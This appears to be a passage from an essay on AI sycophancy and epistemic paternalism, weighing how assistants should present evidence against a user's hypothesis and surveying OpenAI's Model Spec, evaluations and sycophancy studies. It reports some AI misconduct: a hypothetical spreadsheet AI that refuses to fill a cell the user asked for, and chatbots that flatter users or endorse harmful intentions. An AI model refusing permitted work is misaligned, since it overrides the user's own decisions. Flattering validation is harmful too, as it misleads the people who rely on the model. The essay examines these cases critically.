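Apart from withholding evidence, pressing a conclusion on the user is the clearest interference. Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, imagines a budgeting spreadsheet with a built-in AI. The user enters next year's expected income, knowing that a contract is about to pay. The AI objects that they earned half as much last year, can't find the contract, refuses to fill in the cell, and sends them to a Wikipedia page about human biases. The user can't ignore the objection and carry on. A milder version would be an assistant that keeps returning to the seven trials after the user has read them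 and moved on.

An assistant can also push a conclusion on a user by giving a verdict without the evidence. *Althea* (2026) draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin to argue that a system which hands someone a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces their judgement instead of supporting it. That seems too strict when someone asks whether a mushroom is poisonous and only wants to know whether to eat it. The objection is stronger when the user is trying to work something out and would learn more from the ten trials than from being told "it doesn't work".

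By this standard, refusing to show any studies until the user says what would change their mind is less respectful than it looks, because it makes the assistant's help conditional on an exercise the user didn't request. A caveat interferes less, even though it contains an objection, unlike the question.

### Does it need a strong justification?

Jackson describes a widely held presumption against paternalism, under which anyone who interferes must justify the interference. It is less clear that this presumption extends to beliefs. Most philosophers who have written about epistemic paternalism defend at least some of it, but Jackson notes that philosophers also like to argue for controversial claims.

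Mill is an important source of the presumption, but his principle is narrower than the third premise. According to *Paternalism* (Dworkin, 1971), the principle is that a person's own good never justifies compelling them. Mill thought it was a perfectly good reason to argue or even plead with them. He imagined a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, since they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Mill thought we should offer an unrequested warning instead of interfering.

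How much justification an assistant needs should depend on what it does. It needs very little to add a sentence the user can skip, more to put its objection before the answer, and a great deal to refuse to continue.

An assistant could ask for consent before showing contrary evidence, but a question such as "Would you like to see the trials that found no effect?" would reveal that such evidence exists. For most hypotheses this does no harm, and the question works as a short caveat with an offer of more detail. Asking fails only for people who would rather not know that contrary evidence exists.

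### Whether better beliefs are enough

Bullock supports the fourth premise with a thought experiment. Someone plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, and you wake up knowing quantum mechanics. You had no interest in the subject, and the knowledge makes no difference to your life. Most people would think you had a right to be annoyed, so the gain in knowledge doesn't seem to outweigh the intrusion.

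Bullock then presents defenders of epistemic paternalism with a dilemma. If they say that better beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, their view is ordinary paternalism, and it would sometimes favour worse beliefs, since a placebo can relieve pain and an inflated opinion of oneself can help against depression. If they say that better beliefs matter for their own sake, they have to explain why that value should outweigh a person's sovereignty, which it doesn't seem to do in the physics example.

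Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that improving someone's beliefs justifies interference only if every other kind of reason either supports the interference or is neutral. Bullock thinks this is too strict, because a person's claim to be left alone always counts against interfering. He gives the example of Daphne, who took a genetic test because her chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease could have been as high as one in four. She is now pregnant and has decided that she doesn't want the result. Her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the gene and sees her becoming more anxious. Bullock thinks that the benefits of telling her probably outweigh the harm. So even a leading critic of epistemic paternalism accepts some disclosures that the person has explicitly declined, if enough is at stake.

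The premise is plausible, but it seldom settles whether the assistant should correct the user. The supplement user raised the subject themselves and may be about to buy the supplement, so mentioning the seven trials could save them money as well as make their beliefs more accurate. The premise matters more when the belief has no practical consequences. Suppose a user asks for help writing down a family legend that their great-grandfather was a sea captain, and the assistant finds a census record that lists him as a grocer. The user might love to know this, but if they wouldn't, the truth of the correction isn't enough to justify making it.

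The second of the four premises is the weakest. The argument succeeds against an assistant that presses its objections, and to some extent against one that always states them first. It is weak against a short caveat or a representative summary that the user is free to ignore.

### When the user has already asked

The opposing argument is based on what people mean by their questions. Someone who asks "Does this supplement improve memory?" wants to know whether it does, and the answer depends on all ten trials, including the seven unfavourable ones. On this view, the user has already asked for those seven, so the assistant needs no further consent to report them and isn't being paternalistic.

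A user who says "Show me studies that it works" may want only supporting evidence, but is probably often asking, clumsily, whether it works, since few people in Leung and Urminsky's studies said they were looking for confirmation. An assistant that takes every slanted request literally will often give people less than they wanted.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar view into a test of 25 language models. In one part, a simulated user sends a paragraph containing a single false statement, without requesting anything. A model scores well if it corrects the statement, because people who act on false information may defeat their own goals. In another part, the user has an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes enough to give up money for them, and a model loses points for steering the user back towards the money. Anthropic's models supported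 users' agency most overall but were the worst at leaving users' values alone.

The researchers acknowledge that these scores reflect their own view of agency, so the scores don't prove that correction respects people. But the distinction is sensible, because a false belief about a supplement gets in the way of what the user wants, whereas an eccentric value is part of what they want.

Leaving evidence out can mislead. If a user asks what the research shows and the assistant describes three favourable trials but omits seven unfavourable ones, the user will naturally assume there are no unfavourable ones. The answer gives a false impression even though every sentence in it is true. The user also has less control over their inquiry, since they can't decide whether the contrary trials matter without knowing about them. Ahlstrom-Vij makes a related point about epistemic paternalism in general,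 which he thinks often makes it easier for people to form beliefs in an informed way.

The assistant could avoid giving the false impression by labelling its answer "the three trials that found an improvement". That would be honest, because the user could work out that there might be other trials. But in the urn experiment, people who knew only that something was missing hardly corrected for it, so a label may make the answer honest without doing much to prevent the user's mistake.

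The third step in the argument is that no default is neutral, because answers that confirm a user's hypothesis also influence what the user believes. The company has to choose some default, so it can't claim to leave users' beliefs alone by having the assistant confirm their hypotheses.

This last step shows only that the company is responsible for any default, not that all influence is equally objectionable. A confirming answer at least moves the user in a direction they chose, while a challenge moves them in one the assistant chose. The best reply is that the user chose a topic and perhaps a side, but probably didn't choose to become more confident than the ten trials warrant.

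Mill also supports showing users evidence against their hypotheses. In "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion", the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he complains that everyone admits to being fallible but few people take precautions against it. He writes that absolute princes usually have complete confidence in their opinions because they are used to deference. Other people sometimes hear their opinions disputed, and feel the same confidence only about opinions that everyone around them shares. An assistant that always agreed with its users would put them in much the same position as the princes.

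However, in that chapter Mill defended the freedom to speak and to hear. He thought people should want to hear opposing views, but that doesn't entitle anyone to make them listen. His two positions conflict only if the user cannot turn the objections off.

### Requests that are complete as they stand

Some users want only one side of the evidence. Suppose three of ten trials favour a supplement, and a student who has to argue for it in a debate asks for the strongest arguments in its favour. The student knows there are arguments against it and isn't trying to find out whether it works. Showing only the three favourable trials doesn't mislead the student, who asked for evidence selected that way. An assistant that added the other seven on principle would have misunderstood the request.

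Caulfield argues that software must often take people at their word, and that users have a right to be wrong. Users may also be right, as Caulfield was when describing a scene from *Romancing the Stone* to an AI tool while watching the film, to identify an actress. The tool replied that the scene probably didn't exist and that Caulfield had misremembered it, when it could have helped only by accepting the description. Caulfield still welcomes corrections about health and money, and considers deciding when to push back the central problem in designing such tools.

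The student debater may well want the unfavourable trials too, because the other team will bring them up. The assistant can offer them as help with winning the debate, without suggesting that the student should doubt their own side. If the student says no, the assistant should drop the subject.

A user's narrow request is a weaker reason to leave out contrary evidence when other people will rely on the result. Someone who asks for only the three favourable trials to write an advertisement knows that others were left out, but the people who read the advertisement won't. The writer's claim to direct their own inquiry doesn't cover what those readers come to believe. Omitting contrary evidence from a debate speech is less of a concern, because the audience expects one-sided speeches and will hear the other side in a few minutes.

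### One company's judgement

Even if it is acceptable for a friend to volunteer contrary evidence, it could be harder to justify a company doing so for hundreds of millions of people. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (Aird, 2022) quotes Goldman as saying that paternalism by isolated individuals is "quite a different matter" from paternalism by the state "or any other powerful organ of society". According to Bernal and Axtell, Goldman thought that the legitimacy of paternalism depends on the power of whoever controls the information, how much they control, and the rights of the people affected. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that imposes only the most reliable scientific methods everywhere and removes all misleading information. He accepts that there could be very strong reasons not to allow this, even if citizens might end up with far better beliefs.

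Aird presents this worry as a puzzle about false claims during the Covid-19 pandemic. Removing such claims can work. In one study Aird cites, sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. But only governments and very large companies can remove false claims widely enough to matter, and Aird argues that they are among the last institutions we should trust to control what people read.

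Aird writes about bans and censorship, which take information away. An assistant that adds evidence doesn't stop anyone from finding more, so the puzzle applies to it less directly. But someone at the company still has to decide what counts as contrary evidence, and a mistake would affect far more people than a friend's would. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 10,000 of them raised the same correct hypothesis in a given week, 50,000 people would get the same mistaken objection. If the objection unsettled one in twenty of them, 2,500 people would doubt or give up a true belief. A doctor who made the same mistake would mislead only their own patients, some of whom would hear something different from another doctor.

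This objection also applies to the confirming response, which is also one company's policy and hides evidence from just as many people. But the company has less say over which beliefs that policy strengthens, because users choose them.

Scale seems to be a stronger objection to challenge-first answers than to representative ones. A challenge-first assistant has to judge what each user believes and which objection is strongest, and then give that objection the most prominence. A representative answer also takes judgement, for example about whether to include a trial of a slightly different compound. But it doesn't require guessing what the user believes, and outsiders can compare it with the published trials and complain publicly if the company has left some out.

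A representative answer could do more damage than a challenge-first one in one respect. If the assistant wrongly dismisses the studies that found that coffee harms sleep, its summary will push everyone towards thinking that coffee is harmless. A challenge-first assistant would push believers and doubters in opposite directions, so its effects would partly cancel out across the population, though not for any individual. This makes it even more important that outsiders can check the representative summary.

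They would have particular reason to do so when the company has an interest in the answer. Suppose a parent suspects that using a chatbot for homework is harming their child's learning, and asks the chatbot about it. A challenge-first policy would require the chatbot to open with the best evidence that chatbots do no harm. Each sentence of its answer could be accurate, and the company could truthfully say that it treats every hypothesis this way. Under a representative policy, the chatbot would also have to report the experiments in which students did worse after relying on AI, and a journalist could check whether it had.

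## Ways of setting the default

A company that wants its assistant to show users contrary evidence writes rules, trains its models to follow them, and decides which rules users and other businesses can change.

### What the rules ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The latest version, released on 29 October 2026 with the announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

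The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has four rules that bear on contrary evidence.

| Subject | What the assistant should do | What overrides the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question | An explicit instruction |
| Omission | Not withhold information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" | An explicit instruction |
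| Balance | Give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it | An explicit instruction |
| Correction | Briefly point out factual mistakes, then respect the user's decision | A hint from the context or the user's history |

Some of the wording may have changed since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update on how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and the October 2026 version adjusted some defaults.

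Together, these rules favour representative answers. A believer and a sceptic who ask about the supplement should get the same facts, including the seven trials that found no effect. A challenge-first assistant would break the first rule, because it would choose its opening evidence according to what the user believes. The rule on correction allows the assistant to object but limits how far it can press the objection. When a user in one of OpenAI's examples insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant replies that this contradicts the scientific consensus, adds that it isn't there to persuade them, and doesn't argue further.

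The newer version also leaves the decision with the user. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would decide on reflection as their decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. "Show me studies that it works" is a difficult case, because the user may or may not be asking for only one side.

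Users can turn most of this off. When a frustrated user in another example says they don't want to hear both sides, the assistant agrees, explains that balance was only its default, and offers to do the same in future conversations. The rule on correction is easier to override, since a hint is enough. A user who often ignores corrections might therefore stop getting them without choosing to.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also turn the rules off, and their customers may not know. OpenAI gives the example of a developer telling the assistant to argue against affirmative action. By the same logic, a shop that sells supplements could have its assistant present the case for them. OpenAI's usage policies ban some deliberate deception, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT itself must not let third parties introduce omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.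 The supplement user therefore has less protection with the shop's assistant than with ChatGPT, although the shop has more reason to leave out the seven trials.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character may be a better guide than rules in situations nobody foresaw, but outsiders would find it harder to show that a particular answer violated the standard.

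### What the models do

A published rule describes intended behavior, which models may not yet match. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not fully reflect the document, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters.

OpenAI has measured how well some earlier models followed earlier rules in its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a test using 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

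These scores don't measure how often the models volunteer contrary evidence. There were fewer than three conversations per point, most of them simple, and the overall score covers everything from tone to safety. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers, which may have helped it score highest. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often each situation comes up. The scores also measure only how well a model follows OpenAI's rules, not whether those rules are good for users.

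### Why a default matters when users can change it

People tend to keep the option they start with. For example, many more workers save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up. Some people don't know they have a choice, some never get round to making one, and others take the default as advice.

Defaults might work differently in software. People can easily forget about a pension contribution, but an assistant's objections could appear every day, and each one gives the user another reason to turn them off. Confirming answers don't irritate the user in this way. A user who sees only the three favourable trials doesn't know what is missing, so they have no reason to look for a setting that would show it. If this is right, users would keep a default of confirming answers longer than a default of challenges, even if both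 were equally easy to change.

Even users who change a setting depend on the company to honour it. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's standard thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. According to the release notes, it also shortened the extended setting by accident. It did not fully restore that setting until 4 February, so users who had chosen it got reduced thinking time for more than three weeks.

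### Comparing the designs

A company could choose among at least six designs. The table's last column is the least certain because it relies on how people reacted to chatbots in short experiments, not on records of what they switched off.

| Design | Accuracy of belief | Cost in time | Autonomy | Likely to be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge in every answer | Corrects some people but unsettles others who were right | High | Puts the assistant's objection before the user's question | Very likely |
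| Representative answers | Good, if the assistant judges the evidence well | Moderate, or low if one sentence is enough | Leaves the user to weigh the evidence | Probably not often |
| Challenge triggered by stakes or one-sided search | Depends on how well the trigger works | Low for most users | Requires a guess about the user | Less likely than constant challenges |
| Offer to look for contrary evidence | Helps only those who accept | Very low | Asks for consent | Unlikely, but easy to ignore |
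| User setting | Helps only those who turn it on | None for everyone else | Gives the user full control | Off from the start |
| Warning label | Little or no effect so far | Very low | Leaves the answer alone | Unlikely, but easy to ignore |

A rough calculation shows how much the differences might matter. Suppose users bring an assistant 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are wrong. The gains, losses and probabilities are the same as in the starting example for the decision rule, except that representative answers unsettle 1% of the users who are right, instead of 5%. Suppose also that a trigger fires for 60% of users who are wrong and 20% of those who are right. Assume that an offer takes a tenth as long to read as the evidence, that 30% of users accept it, and that 5% of users turn on a setting.

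| Design | Net benefit per 1,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Challenge in every answer | −100 |
| Representative evidence in every answer | +220 |
| Representative evidence when triggered | +228 |
| Representative evidence for those who accept an offer | +46 |
| Representative evidence for those who turn on a setting | +11 |

All of these numbers are invented. The large gaps arise because most people don't use an offer or a setting, so it can be excellent for those who do and still do little good overall. The gap between constant and triggered evidence is too small to be meaningful. The benefit of triggered evidence would fall from 228 to 136 if the trigger fired for only 40% of the users who are wrong, while the benefit of constant evidence would fall to 176 if a fifth of all users switched it off.

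The choice between those two therefore depends on how good the trigger is. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an assistant should be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high, and should hold back if the user might find its input preachy or irrelevant. The first part agrees with the decision rule. The second would make the assistant more pleasant, but people strongly attached to a mistaken belief may be the most likely to find evidence against it preachy.

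An assistant would do better to use the stakes and wording of a question to decide how thoroughly to check the evidence, and then decide how much counterevidence to mention based on what it finds. Neither high stakes nor a one-sided question shows that the user is wrong. Someone who asks for studies showing that coffee harms sleep, for example, is probably right. The assistant might give that user half a sentence about the three studies that found no harm, while it would give the supplement user the three-to-seven split at the start of the answer.

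An offer to show contrary evidence works better if it includes the main fact, as in "Seven of the ten trials found no effect. Shall I go through them?" Users who decline that offer still learn the main fact, but they would learn almost nothing from "Shall I look for evidence against this?" Too many offers can become tiresome. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a model to use fewer teasers at the end of its answers, including ones that began "If you want…".

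Existing settings mostly control how an assistant sounds. ChatGPT users can choose a style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes research in progress at MIT by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo that separates verbal sycophancy, such as flattery and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, which is moving the answer towards the user's belief. They hope to find the right level for each person, such as more encouragement for a nervous new employee and less for an experienced manager. The distinction would be useful in a settings menu, because a company could let users choose as much reassurance as they like without changing how much of the evidence they see.

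### Do warning labels work?

A warning label is attractive because the company can add one without changing the assistant's answers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people. Each participant talked with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own life. The model had instructions to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

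One group saw no label. The other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The simplest label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The table shows how the other two labels changed people's ratings, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

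| Rating | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the changes in the first three rows are statistically significant. People trusted the chatbot a little less, but the labels did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

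The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much as they reduced the chatbot's apparent objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so neither of these labels counted as ineffective. For willingness to repair the relationship, the longer warning did count as ineffective. Labels might therefore help slightly but are unlikely to help much.

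Changing the content of an answer can have a much larger effect than putting a label above it. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues on past conflicts, people's ratings of how far they were in the right differed by about one point on a seven-point scale between the disapproving and affirming chatbots. The better of the two labels lowered such ratings by only about 0.14 points, assuming a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The disapproving chatbot still isn't a model to copy.

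This fits the urn experiment, in which a general warning was also of little use. From the labels, users learn that the chatbot may be wrongly agreeing with them, but not whether it is doing so now or what it has left out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two further explanations. The labels did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot, and that feeling may be how it influences them. People may also assume that a general warning applies only to others. Such a label could be a bad choice for a company, since it makes people less likely to return without clearly improving their judgement.

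However, every group used the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment did not directly compare labels with better answers. It also covered only one conversation, about a personal conflict. A specific label such as "this answer describes three of ten trials" might do better on a factual question, though a label that specific is really a caveat.

### Training the assistant to answer differently

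One way to change the answers is to train the model to consider other people's points of view. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a model a description of a conflict and have it identify who else is affected. The model writes several possible replies, then plays each person and accepts or vetoes each reply. For the user who refused to lend their sister money, the model would accept or veto replies as the sister. The researchers then train the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

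In tests after training, the models endorsed 3.4% of people's stated intentions to cause harm, down from 34.4%. In conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 34.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% before training. The researchers also gave the models the same conflict twice, told once by each side. The models cleared both narrators in 26.6% of cases, down from 62.9%.

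These were mostly small open models, and the tests measured whose side the models took, not whether their advice was good or how it affected the people who read it. A model can also only guess at the sister's objections. As a side effect, the training made some models answer as though they were one of the people in the story and describe hurt feelings as their own, until the researchers trained them to stop.

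### The incentive to keep users pleased

Companies have to want such changes, but many users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Pressure from users can affect the default. According to the release notes for a ChatGPT update on 3 March 2026, the new version cut "unnecessary" caveats in response to user feedback. Many caveats probably are unnecessary, and cutting them saves time. But users are in a poor position to judge which ones, because someone who finds a caveat about seven failed trials annoying may be the person who needs it. It is unclear from the release notes whether useful caveats also became rarer.

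OpenAI relies partly on competition to protect users. In the 2025 Model Spec, it says it gives developers broad latitude because those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition plausibly limits restrictions, since users notice when an assistant refuses to help and can go elsewhere, but it is much less likely to prevent omissions. In the search engine experiments, people rated one-sided pages about equally useful whichever side they showed, so an assistant that leaves out half of the evidence may not lose users.

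The incentive has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy did not make their chatbot more popular, and a business that pays for research help will lose money if the research is wrong. AI companies also have reputations to protect, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update. But these pressures work best against flattery that people can see. Raux told LaMontagne that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help users.

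Outside researchers can test part of this by asking an assistant about the same 500 claims three times, as a believer, as a sceptic and as someone with no opinion, and checking whether the facts in the answers change. OpenAI's rule on sycophancy requires the facts to stay the same. The researchers could also compare each answer with a published review of the evidence, because an assistant could pass the first test by leaving out the same trials for everyone.

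Only the company that runs an assistant can easily find out how the default affects users. It could randomly give some users representative answers and others the current default, then ask both groups factual questions a few weeks later. Detecting a rise in correct answers from 78% to 80% would take about 6,500 people in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The company could also ask people whether they regretted decisions they made with the assistant's help. Ratings given straight after an answer can't measure this, because the user doesn't yet know how the decision will turn out.

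The most informative result would show the two goals in conflict. Suppose representative answers made users more accurate but led 1% of them to leave. A company that published both numbers and kept the representative default would give good evidence that it puts its users' accuracy ahead of their approval. If it published only satisfaction ratings, outsiders could not tell whether its default helped users or just pleased them.
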